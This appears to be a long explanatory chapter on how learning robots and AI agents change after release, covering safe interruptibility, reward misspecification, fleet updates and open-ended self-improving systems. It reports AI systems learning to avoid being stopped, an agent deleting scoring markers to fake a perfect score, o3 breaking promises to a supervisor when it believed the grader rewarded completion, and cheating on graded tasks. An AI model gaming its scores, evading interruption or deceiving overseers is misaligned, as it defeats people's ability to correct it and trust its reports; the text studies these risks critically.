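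Reproduction is considerably easier to limit in robots than in bacteria. A fleet might have 10,000 robots, where a vat might hold a trillion bacteria. Each robot takes hours or days to build, and people can inspect every one. A lock that fails once in a million copies has only about a 1 per cent chance of failing anywhere in a fleet of 10,000, but it would be poor protection for a vat of bacteria. Self-copying software is more like bacteria, because it can reach very large numbers quickly.

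The bacterial figures don't account for theft of the secret key that a manufacturer uses to approve new robots. Mutations break a kill switch in one cell at a time, but a thief with the key could approve any number of robots at once. The formula doesn't cover this either, because it applies only when copies fail independently. For a fleet of a few thousand robots, a stolen key or a dishonest employee is probably a greater threat than a one-in-a-million copying error.

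## How learning changes a robot after release

A fingerprint check can confirm that a patrol robot left the factory with approved software, but the result soon goes out of date if the robot learns on the job. Learning can change a single robot overnight, much faster than selection, which needs many robots and several rounds of copying to change a fleet. How much this weakens human control depends mainly on whether anyone tests the changed policy before the robot acts on it.

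### Frozen, batch and continual learning

Suppose the patrol robot scrapes a shelf in a narrow aisle. If its manufacturer froze the policy after training, the robot will probably scrape the shelf again the next night. With batch learning, the manufacturer adds its recording of the scrape to thousands of others, trains a new version, tests it and sends it out a month later. With continual learning, the robot adjusts its own steering after the scrape and starts its next round with a policy that nobody has tested.

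| | Frozen | Batch, with approval | Continual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used for learning after release | None | Recordings and human corrections from weeks of work | Each experience as it happens |
| What changes | No parameters | All parameters at once, when a new version arrives | Parameters, a little at a time |
| What people can test beforehand | The policy that will run | The policy that will run until the next version | The starting policy, the learning rule and any limits on it |

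A robot's behaviour can change after release even if its parameters are frozen. *VLRLA* (2026) adds a module to a robot model that learns from the history of the robot's observations, actions and rewards. The robot gets better at its task as the history grows, although its parameters stay the same. An owner who tests such a robot with an empty history sees only how it behaves before this learning begins. The robot may be easy to correct, though, because deleting the history should restore the behaviour that the owner tested.

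Batch learning now uses robots' own attempts as well as human demonstrations. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot models, describes training data growing from tens of thousands of remote-controlled demonstrations to tens of thousands of hours of experience from many robots. *π\*0.6* (Ren, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence puts a robot to work, records its attempts, and has people take over when it needs correcting. The method labels actions by how much better or worse they turned out than expected, so the model can learn from failures too. The resulting model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine.

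Testing takes time, which limits how often a policy can change. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials, its manufacturer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. At a minute each, these would take one robot 50 hours, or ten robots five hours. Monthly updates leave plenty of time for this, and nightly updates might too. A robot that learns after every trip would have a different policy long before the test finished.

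### What a robot gains by learning

A frozen policy can fail when the robot's body changes. Suppose the patrol robot has two drive wheels half a metre apart, and one loses 1 per cent of its diameter through wear. When the good wheel has rolled 10 metres, the worn one has rolled 9.9, so the robot has turned by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. If it steers only by counting wheel turns, it will run into the shelving. A robot that learns can compare the count with what its camera shows and correct for the difference between the wheels.

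Repairing the robot's steering requires changing only one number. The designer can let the robot adjust that number by up to 5 per cent and test the robot at both limits before release. Retraining billions of parameters might also fix the steering, but it could change how the robot behaves around people.

Designers can also prepare some adaptations in advance. *Exploring the Effects of Robotic Design on Learning and Neural Control* (Powers, 2021) describes a soft robot that rolls on flat ground when its inner bladder is full. When the bladder deflates, the robot flattens and crawls like an inchworm, which lets it climb slopes of up to about 14 degrees. An automated search in simulation found suitable shapes and movements before anyone built the robot. An engineer can test both ways of moving, but the robot has no other way to cross a surface where neither works.

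The case for continual learning is strongest where nobody can foresee the conditions and the robot can't wait for help from its manufacturer, as in a flooded mine with no connection to the surface. The case is weaker for a warehouse patrol robot, which can usually stop and call the guard.

### How a robot learns the wrong lesson from being stopped

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. It earns a reward of 0.6 for indoor work and 1 for outdoor work. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing for that trip.

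Suppose it uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The software keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acting as well as possible. After each action, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and the learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The $\max$ selects the best action available in that situation.

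If the software treats a whole outdoor trip as one action, there is no later reward to add. If the estimate starts at 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, an interrupted trip lowers the estimate to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and a completed trip then raises it to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1. If every other trip ends in a shutdown, the estimate falls below 6 on the thirteenth trip. With further trips it would settle around 5, the average of 10 and 0. The robot therefore stays in and sorts boxes, although its owner still values outdoor work more.

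This robot only wastes some time, but the same way of learning from reward can make a robot harder to stop. If one guard stops the patrol robot more often than the others, the robot will earn less reward in the aisles where that guard walks and will learn to avoid them. It can learn this without a survival goal or any concept of a guard.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to solve this problem by deleting the interrupted trips from the data is also likely to introduce a bias. If people step in only when the robot is about to crash on a ramp, the remaining data contain only trips on which the ramp caused no trouble, so the robot learns that the ramp is safe.

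### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, not as part of its surroundings. The robot's actual behaviour becomes a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}}(a\,|\,s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a\,|\,s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\,|\,s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the behaviour that people impose, such as stopping or backing away from an edge. $I(s)$ is the chance that situation $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the chance that the robot's software then carries it out. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, even as $\theta_t$ rises to 1. Such a learner acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek out the stop button.

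Whether forced stops change what a robot learns depends on how it values the next step. Suppose the outdoor trip has two steps, in which the robot first goes out and then either carries a box for 10 points or stops for 0. When it rains, a person forces it to stop. Q-learning values going out by the best action available outside, which is still carrying a box, so going out remains worth 10 points (ignoring the small discount) however often people force a stop.

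A related method called Sarsa replaces the $\max$ with the value of the action the robot actually took next. Half the time that action was the forced stop, so going out is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, whether or not the robot carried it out, which brings the value of going out back to about 10.

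Sarsa accounts for the robot's own random exploratory moves, so it tends to keep the robot further from the top of a staircase than Q-learning does. Safe Sarsa keeps this advantage because it still counts those moves and leaves out only the ones that people forced.

The choice of learning method isn't enough if the software records the wrong action. Suppose the log shows that the robot chose to carry a box and received no reward, when a person had forced it to stop. Q-learning then lowers its estimate for carrying boxes to 5, and the robot stays inside after all. The engineer has to record the forced stop as the action.

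### What the proof assumes

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite list of situations, each of which the robot can reach from any other. The robot must try every action in every situation again and again, while the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. These conditions guarantee good behaviour in the long run, but don't limit how badly the robot behaves in its first month. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer chose the right reward.

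The requirement that the robot be able to return to every situation is the hardest to accept. A robot that breaks at the bottom of a staircase can't go back to the top and try something else. People most need to interrupt a robot in cases like this.

If people stop the robot every time it reaches a certain place, it can't learn what lies beyond. The proof avoids this problem by having the robot occasionally ignore the stop signal. One permitted schedule sets the probability of obeying the signal at step $t$ to $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\ln t$, so after a million steps the robot still ignores it about 7 per cent of the time. This hardly matters if a step lasts a tenth of a second and the guard holds the button down, but it matters a great deal if one step is a whole trip down the stairs. An owner might reasonably refuse to let the robot ignore the signal and accept that it will never learn about places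 where people always stop it.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic world. They present it as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It shows that great learning ability needn't lead to resistance, but no computer could run the agent. The result also doesn't apply to a language-model agent that has already learned about off switches from its training text.

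"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether every learning method can easily be made safely interruptible. One doubtful case is policy search, which directly adjusts the robot's rule for choosing actions. Engineers often use such methods to teach robots to walk. Scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's shutdown every night at 2 a.m., are another open problem. The robot should prepare for these, for instance by not starting down a ramp at 1.59, so it can't simply act as if the shutdown will never come.

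Excluding human interventions from a robot's learning would also conflict with the way robot companies now train their products. Physical Intelligence wants its robots to learn from the moments when people take over, because a person who grabs the controls is often correcting a mistake. But a robot that learned from every intervention would also learn from those unrelated to its mistakes, such as being stopped because of rain. The software therefore needs a way to distinguish corrections from other interventions. A simple design could have separate controls for "stop" and "that was wrong", with only the second affecting what the robot learns, though someone in a hurry may well press the wrong one.

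### Harm during trial and error

A robot that learns by trial and error will make mistakes as it learns. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes VLAC, a system that raised robots' success rates on four handling tasks from about 30 per cent to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts. If the rate rose steadily, a robot would have failed about 80 times in those attempts. That many failures may be acceptable if the robot learns a useful skill and only drops objects, but not if it falls down a staircase each time.

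People reduced the number of attempts needed by replaying demonstrations and guiding the robots' exploration. This made learning 50 per cent more efficient and raised the final success rate to as much as 100 per cent. Practice in simulation also avoids real damage, to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

A protective device can block dangerous actions during learning, but the robot may then never learn why they are dangerous. If a cliff sensor always stops the patrol robot at the top of the stairs, the robot never experiences a fall. A safely interruptible learner also learns nothing from being stopped, so it could keep trying to drive over the edge for years, and would succeed if the sensor failed. The designer could add a penalty for setting off the sensor to teach the robot to avoid the stairs. This is reasonable for a staircase, but the same penalty attached to the guard's button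 would teach the robot to avoid the guard.

### Rewards that miss the aim

Careful exploration doesn't help if the robot is learning the wrong thing. Orseau and Armstrong mention a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever, because it couldn't lose while the game was paused. A patrol robot that earns a point per checkpoint could learn to shuttle between two nearby checkpoints. If it finds this shortcut after release, the owner's original tests will not have covered it.

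Many newer systems get their reward from another model. One such model, VLAC, uses images from the robot's cameras to estimate how far a task has progressed. Its developers trained it on deliberately mismatched examples so that it could detect when the robot was stuck or undoing its own work. This precaution is sensible because the robot will learn any behaviour that the model rewards by mistake. If a half-closed box looks closed on camera, the robot will learn to half-close boxes, and its measured success rate will rise.

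### New skills that overwrite old safeguards

A neural network uses the same parameters for many skills, so training it on a new task can damage a skill it already has. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the patrol robot's speed at corners depends on a single learned number, $v$. Its safety training penalised $(v-0.5)^2$, which set $v$ to 0.5 metres a second. Its manufacturer then trains it for urgent deliveries, with a penalty of $(v-1.5)^2$. If the new data contain only deliveries, $v$ moves to 1.5 and the robot no longer takes corners at the safe speed.

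Training on both tasks at once doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The speed that minimises

$$(v-0.5)^2 + (v-1.5)^2$$

is 1.0 metre a second, still twice the safe speed. The robot can satisfy both aims only if it has separate speeds for blind corners and open aisles.

Powers found that a robot's body can make such conflicts easier to resolve. He modelled a two-wheeled robot that had to reach a light from four starting positions, and tried 14,641 controller settings for each of 6,561 arrangements of its two light sensors. With the usual symmetrical sensors, only 57 settings worked from all four positions. With the best arrangement, which was lopsided, 2,255 did. Training is more likely to find a setting that works from every position when there are about 40 times as many of them. But this controller had only two adjustable numbers, so the result is weak evidence about models with billions.

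Safeguards are better kept where training can't change them. A separate speed limiter, for example, works the same way after every update. But some safeguards depend on the learned policy, such as slowing down for a child partly hidden by a trolley. For these, the manufacturer has to include old safety examples in each new batch of training data and repeat the old safety tests. Testing deliveries alone would miss a robot that had forgotten to slow down, because its deliveries would be faster.

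### One lesson for thousands of robots

In fleet learning, many robots contribute experience to a shared policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that updated such a policy during deployment with experience from up to 96 robots, without further expert demonstrations. It also describes an earlier system, SOP, which collects the robots' experience and people's interventions and sends updated policies back to the robots.

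The main benefit of robots sharing what they learn is experience of rare events. If a single robot encounters a burst pipe once in ten years, a fleet of 10,000 encounters one nearly three times a day. After the first few, every robot could respond correctly, including those that have never encountered a leak.

Errors spread the same way. Suppose each of the 10,000 robots works eight hours a day and collides once every 10,000 hours on average, so the fleet has eight collisions a day. If a faulty update makes collisions ten times as common, there will be 80 the next day. If the manufacturer had first sent the update to 100 robots for a week, it would have expected five or six collisions among them instead of about one every two weeks, and would very probably have noticed the increase.

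A trial also delays repairs. If the old version causes the 80 collisions and the update fixes them, a week's trial leaves 9,900 robots with the fault. They would have about 550 collisions that week, compared with about 55 if they were repaired at once. A manufacturer can justify skipping the trial for a repair that only makes robots slower or stops them sooner, but a mistake in the repair would then reach the whole fleet too.

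Pooling can also spread a lesson to places where it is wrong. Suppose half of a fleet's outdoor trips are at rainy sites, where people interrupt 90 per cent of them, and half are at dry sites, where people interrupt none. A learner that counts interruptions as failures records a 45 per cent failure rate and values outdoor work at 5.5. If the shared policy doesn't distinguish between the sites, every robot stays indoors, including those at dry sites, where outdoor work is still worth 10. The people at the dry sites could not work out why from their own robots' records.

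### Wiener and Samuel

People debated whether a learning machine could surpass its makers long before these systems existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician known for the book *Cybernetics*, rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put in. His main evidence was a program that played checkers. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the value of the pieces and their mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and calculated which weights best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

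Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but feared they would understand it too late. A factory that makes as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner, who can switch it off at any time but learns only afterwards that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that began beating him early on, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. Samuel replied to Wiener in Science that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's rules. Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's later fears were "almost paranoid" and largely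 unjustified, and complained that Wiener's followers blamed computers for human failings.

The two hardly disagreed about how the program worked. Samuel was right that its learning followed rules a person had written, and that there is no need to suppose it had a will. But the box-carrying robot also follows its programmer's rules when it learns to stay indoors. Its preference for indoor work is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, though nobody wanted it. Samuel's argument therefore helps establish who is responsible for a learned behaviour, but doesn't show that anyone can predict it or stop it in time.

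Wiener also overstated how far the checkers program had escaped its maker's fully effective control. The program, like a chess computer, could choose only moves on a board, and the programmer could stop the learning or restore the old weights at any time. His worry about speed applies much better to a fleet of robots that updates itself while it works among people.

### Unitree's self-improving robots

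In October 2026 Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, presented Unitree Rehearsal, a plan to automate much of the work of improving robots. It is a form of batch learning in which AI agents do most of the engineers' work. The company had built between 10,000 and 20,000 of its G1 humanoids since May 2024, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’*.

Xataka's *La carrera entre China y EEUU por los humanoides* describes a repeating process in which AI agents look for research papers, write control code, then test and train it in simulation. The best results have to pass a check before they go onto real robots. A separate evaluation system then scores the results, with human input when necessary, and the next round begins.

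The human role in Wang's plan shrank between August and October. In August, he described AI writing the control code while people evaluated and scored it, as the Singapore newspaper Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：在推动物理AI机器人模型研发* (2026) reported. By October, the plan was for people only occasionally to give the system a push, tick a box or offer feedback, according to Zaobao's *宇树王兴兴：具身智能最快明年迎ChatGPT时刻* (2026). TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* (2026) also reports that people will still assess performance, but that Wang aims to automate as much as possible. Under this plan, people would mainly judge how well a robot performs rather than whether its code is sound.

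Nvidia has run a similar loop on robot arms. In its ENPIRE system, AI coding agents rewrote the training software, tested it on real robots and kept the changes that worked. The tasks included cutting zip ties and fitting graphics cards. Eight agents reached a 99 per cent success rate in two hours, while a single agent took nearly five, according to Techzine's *AI agents take over robot training at Nvidia*. Researchers mainly reviewed what the agents had produced overnight.

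The 99 per cent figure counts success within eight attempts at each part of a task, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44 per cent of them would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding within eight. ENPIRE's robots used each failure to adjust the next attempt, so their first-try success rate could be higher or lower than 44 per cent. Retrying is acceptable when fastening a zip tie but not when carrying a patient, because a failed attempt could injure the patient.

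Xataka notes that Unitree's version is closer to a proof of concept. Wang acknowledges that robots still often fail to grasp unfamiliar objects, and he says in Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026) that automated self-improvement has advanced more slowly in robotics than in large AI models.

People have most reason to keep control of scoring, because the score determines which code survives. If the evaluation system rewards quick cleaning but doesn't detect when a robot brushes against a child, later versions may brush against children more often. Occasional human checks are a weak defence, because someone who watches 20 trials will probably miss a fault that appears in one trial in 100.

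Wang says that Unitree could easily afford to use 10,000 robots for testing and evaluation. If each robot ran one trial a minute, they could complete the three million trials that a one-in-a-million standard requires in five hours. But nobody could watch all the trials, so Unitree would have to rely on its evaluation system to detect faults.

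## Open-ended learning and goals the designer did not choose

Unitree's AI agents write and test control code, but people still decide which tasks the robots should master. In open-ended learning, people don't choose the tasks. The system has no final task and keeps producing new goals or skills for as long as it runs. It proposes a goal or a variant of itself, tries it, keeps the result if it is new or useful, and builds the next proposal on what it has kept. A patrol robot might set itself the goal of pushing open a stiff door, keep that skill, and then use it to explore the storeroom behind it.

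*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. Roughly, novel means that the system's later products become harder to predict from any fixed body of knowledge, and learnable means that an observer who studies more of its history can predict them better. A guard who studied an open-ended robot for a month and then stopped would therefore get worse and worse at predicting it, but one who kept studying it might keep up.

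### How three open-ended systems work

Suppose a computer is searching for a controller that will get a robot from its charger to an exit behind a long wall. If the computer scores controllers by how close the robot finishes to the exit, it will favour those that drive straight at the wall and stop there, because going round the wall means driving away from the exit first, which lowers the score.

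Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, ignores the exit. In this example it would describe each attempt $x$ by where the robot finished, and score it by the average distance to the $k$ nearest earlier finishing points:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i).$$

With $k = 3$, a robot that stops at the wall scores 0.3 if the three nearest earlier robots finished 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres away. A robot that wanders into an empty corner scores 6 if the nearest three finished 5, 6 and 7 metres away. The search keeps the second robot and tries variations on it, and eventually one of them goes round the wall. But the bottom of a staircase is also a new place to finish, so the search would also give a high score to the first robot that fell down the stairs.

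*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that invents tasks as well as solutions. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. It starts with an easy course and creates new ones by copying existing courses and adding gaps, stumps or rougher terrain. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, but POET regularly tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

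In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on one knee. A copy of it went to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. Nobody had planned the stumps to teach this. When the copy returned to the flat course, it outperformed the version that had stayed there.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to software that rewrites itself. An older theoretical design, the Gödel machine, would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement, which is almost never possible in practice. The newer system replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the program that lets it edit files and run commands. A parent agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own program. If the copy runs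 and can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents.

An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score or few offspring. If the system simply divided each agent's score by one more than its number of offspring, an agent with no offspring that solved 40 per cent of its tasks would count for 40, while one with four offspring that solved 50 per cent would count for 10. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection, because a mediocre one may contain an idea that proves useful later.

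After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a test based on repairing real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and ways to review their own work. Versions of the system without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse. The language model's parameters never changed, so the whole gain came from changes to the program around it.

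A coding test also measures something close to the ability to rewrite code, so improvement on one helped with the other. But getting better at checking doors doesn't make a robot better at redesigning its own controller.

### Why this strains control

When a robot has a set task, an inspector knows what counts as failure and can test for it. The owner of a patrol robot with open-ended learning can still test a list of things it must never do, but can't list in advance the skills it will learn. Testing each skill as it appears isn't enough, because skills combine. A robot that can push doors and carry boxes can prop open a fire door, even if each skill is harmless on its own. Twenty skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test.

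A robot that explores by itself also learns skills in an order that nobody chose. It may learn to open doors months before it learns anything about why some of them are closed, whereas a course for human guards would teach which doors to leave shut before giving them the keys.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace the difficulty to the designer's indirect influence on the result. The designer has an ideal objective, such as a useful and harmless patrol robot, but the search follows an explicit incentive, such as novelty, which the designer hopes will lead there. A robot that can learn then acquires incentives of its own, perhaps an attraction to unfamiliar sensor readings. Things can go wrong at either step. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules and waits to see what people make.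 Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, describes simulations in which even the rewards change as the surroundings do.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that it may sometimes be desirable for an agent to outgrow its incentives. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, yet people use contraception and care about justice, and most of us are glad of it. By analogy, a robot that outgrew a badly chosen reward might be better than one that pursued it faithfully. I don't find this very reassuring. A designer who had built us to reproduce would have regarded contraception as a loss of control. The analogy also rests on a single case, and the people who judge it a success are themselves its product.

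Designers can filter out results that look dangerous, but the filter will also discard some harmless oddities that an open-ended search depends on. Suppose a useful skill takes ten intermediate steps, each of which looks pointless when it first appears, and the filter wrongly rejects 30 per cent of harmless novelties. The chance that all ten steps survive is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent. At a 5 per cent rejection rate, it is about 60 per cent. The search may find another route, but a strict filter will tend to leave only small variations on what the robot could already do. A lenient filter lets more through, including any dangerous results the inspector failed to recognise.

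No one knows how bad this trade-off is. People have reshaped the products of evolution by breeding dogs and tame foxes, and the foxes took only about 30 generations. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to solve a problem caused ecological havoc without solving it. Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring predictability by running an open-ended search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random choices. The more similar the skills the copies end up with, the more a designer can learn from a trial run about the next one.

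### Whether advanced AI needs open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, and that large models trained on internet data now make such systems feasible. Roughly, they reason that a system can't go far beyond human knowledge unless it keeps discovering things that people didn't know and can learn from. They also consider the safety of such systems a critical research subject.

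*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that open-ended AI systems gain creativity but become harder to control. Guidance that worked early on may stop working as the system changes, so somebody has to keep updating it. Most methods of aligning AI with human values also depend on an explicit objective that a person wrote down, and open-ended systems have no such objective to correct.

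Open-endedness could be both necessary for superhuman AI and unsafe to deploy today. The argument for it also applies much better to a research system than to a warehouse robot. A patrol robot doesn't need to make discoveries, and its owner would probably be content if it stopped learning once it could check doors properly.

### What training on many tasks spreads

Open-ended systems meet a great variety of tasks, so it matters what variety does to a learner. It can certainly remove some bad habits. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how such habits spread, using an equation that biologists apply to evolution:

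$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Here $s$ is how strongly an attempt shows some trait, $\omega$ is the factor by which a round of training changes the probability of that attempt, and $\Delta T$ is the resulting change in the trait's average level. (There is a second term for traits measured inside the model, where the measurement itself can shift.)

Suppose a patrol robot makes ten delivery runs and passes close to people on five of them. Four of the close runs arrive on time, but only one of the other five does. Training makes each punctual run 1.2 times as likely and each late run 0.8 times as likely. After one round, the share of runs that pass close to people rises from 50 per cent to (4 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = 56 per cent, although the reward contains nothing about people.

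Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompts included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests.

A designer can break such a link by varying the training. If the robot also practises in wide aisles, where it can keep its distance from people without losing time, passing close to them doesn't raise its score there. This doesn't work for a habit that raises the score in every setting, and trying to please whatever does the scoring may be such a habit.

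Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 for that habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of the model from several stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool.

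| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing two copies is useful because a single copy could have become more honest just from exposure to a lot of text about honesty. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, reports the same pattern in a second test about falsifying regulatory reports.

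However, the experiment compares more training with less, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Better measurements could help test this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

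If a robot makes 10,000 attempts at one task, a trick specific to that task gets 10,000 chances to improve. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each specific trick gets 100 chances, while a strategy that works on every task still gets 10,000. In the toy model, the prediction requires that thinking about the reward makes the system better at its tasks on average, and that this advantage carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model's author calls several of its assumptions unrealistic.

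This argument applies to good strategies as well as bad ones. As one reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic also works across many tasks. So does reading the instructions carefully. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded truthfulness, awareness of risk and other beneficial traits in fields including health, science and education to study whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. Varied training may spread any general behaviour that is rewarded, so the choice of reward matters more.

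The evidence for reward-seeking is also less uniform than the o3 table suggests. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model has had, or what kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained in the worst environments it could find. That model cheated freely on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

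### What would have to hold for robots

None of these experiments involved a robot. For the results to apply to one, its policy would need some representation of how people score it. Redwood Research gives the example of a learned pattern that makes an AI grab rubbish whenever rubbish is near. This habit differs from a motive that favours any action the system expects to earn reward. A small policy trained only to drive down corridors has no obvious way to acquire such a motive, but a language-model agent might, because its training text included a great deal about tests and examiners.

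The scoring would also need something in common from task to task. If one camera-based model checks whether boxes are closed, dishes are stacked and doors are shut, then making the scene look right on camera works on every task. If a scale scores one task and a door switch another, the robot can learn much less about scoring in general. Making the scene look right would also have to be easier than doing the task, but often the simplest way to make a door look shut is to shut it.

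Finally, the robot has to learn from rewards. A robot that only imitates human demonstrations has no score to pursue, although it may have inherited the tendency to pursue one if its policy was built from a language model that learned from rewards. A robot seems most likely to meet all the conditions if it runs on a language model and practises hundreds of household tasks while another trained model scores its performance. Most robots now in use probably don't meet them all.

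### People still set the tests

The best reply is that open-ended systems have been much less open than their name implies. A designer decided that novelty search should compare robots by where they finish. POET's walkers can meet new stumps and gaps, but their environments never include a person who can switch them off. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its benchmarks or its rules for choosing parents, so it is still a breeder setting in Boudry's terms.

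People may also be able to predict which behaviours a test will lead to. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes measuring, before reinforcement learning began, how common a behaviour was and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. The developers used those measurements to predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. A designer with such forecasts could reject a bad reward function before training on it. But the method only works for behaviours that somebody has already thought to measure, and the main worry in open-ended learning is behaviours nobody has seen yet.

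The tests a designer sets may not measure the right thing. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they falsely reported using a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring software looked for. The same problem arose earlier with the program that deleted its answer files, but here the agent wrote the change on purpose to raise its score.

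Researchers also keep loosening the limits. *Enhanced POET* (2020) is an attempt to generate an unlimited supply of new challenges. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that judges an agent partly by all its descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The reply is therefore right about a system whose designers set the tests and prevent it from changing them, but it gets weaker as designers give the system more control over how it improves.

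Physical limits are more reliable because they don't require designers to foresee the robot's behaviour. A 50-kilogram robot has about 6 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 metres a second and about 56 at 1.5 metres a second. A separate limiter that holds the robot to the lower speed caps its energy at about 6 joules whatever it has learned, but doesn't stop it from blocking a fire exit.

### Sandboxes, goal limits and staged release

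Most open-ended learning already takes place in a sandbox, an enclosed computer environment or simulation that the system shouldn't be able to affect anything outside of. Zhang and colleagues used one and had people oversee the experiments. A simulated robot can fall down the stairs without breaking anything, which is a large advantage over trial and error on a real staircase. The sandbox must still contain the system as it develops new skills, and this is much easier with a walking robot that can only move its legs than with an agent that writes code. Astral Codex Ten mentions a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

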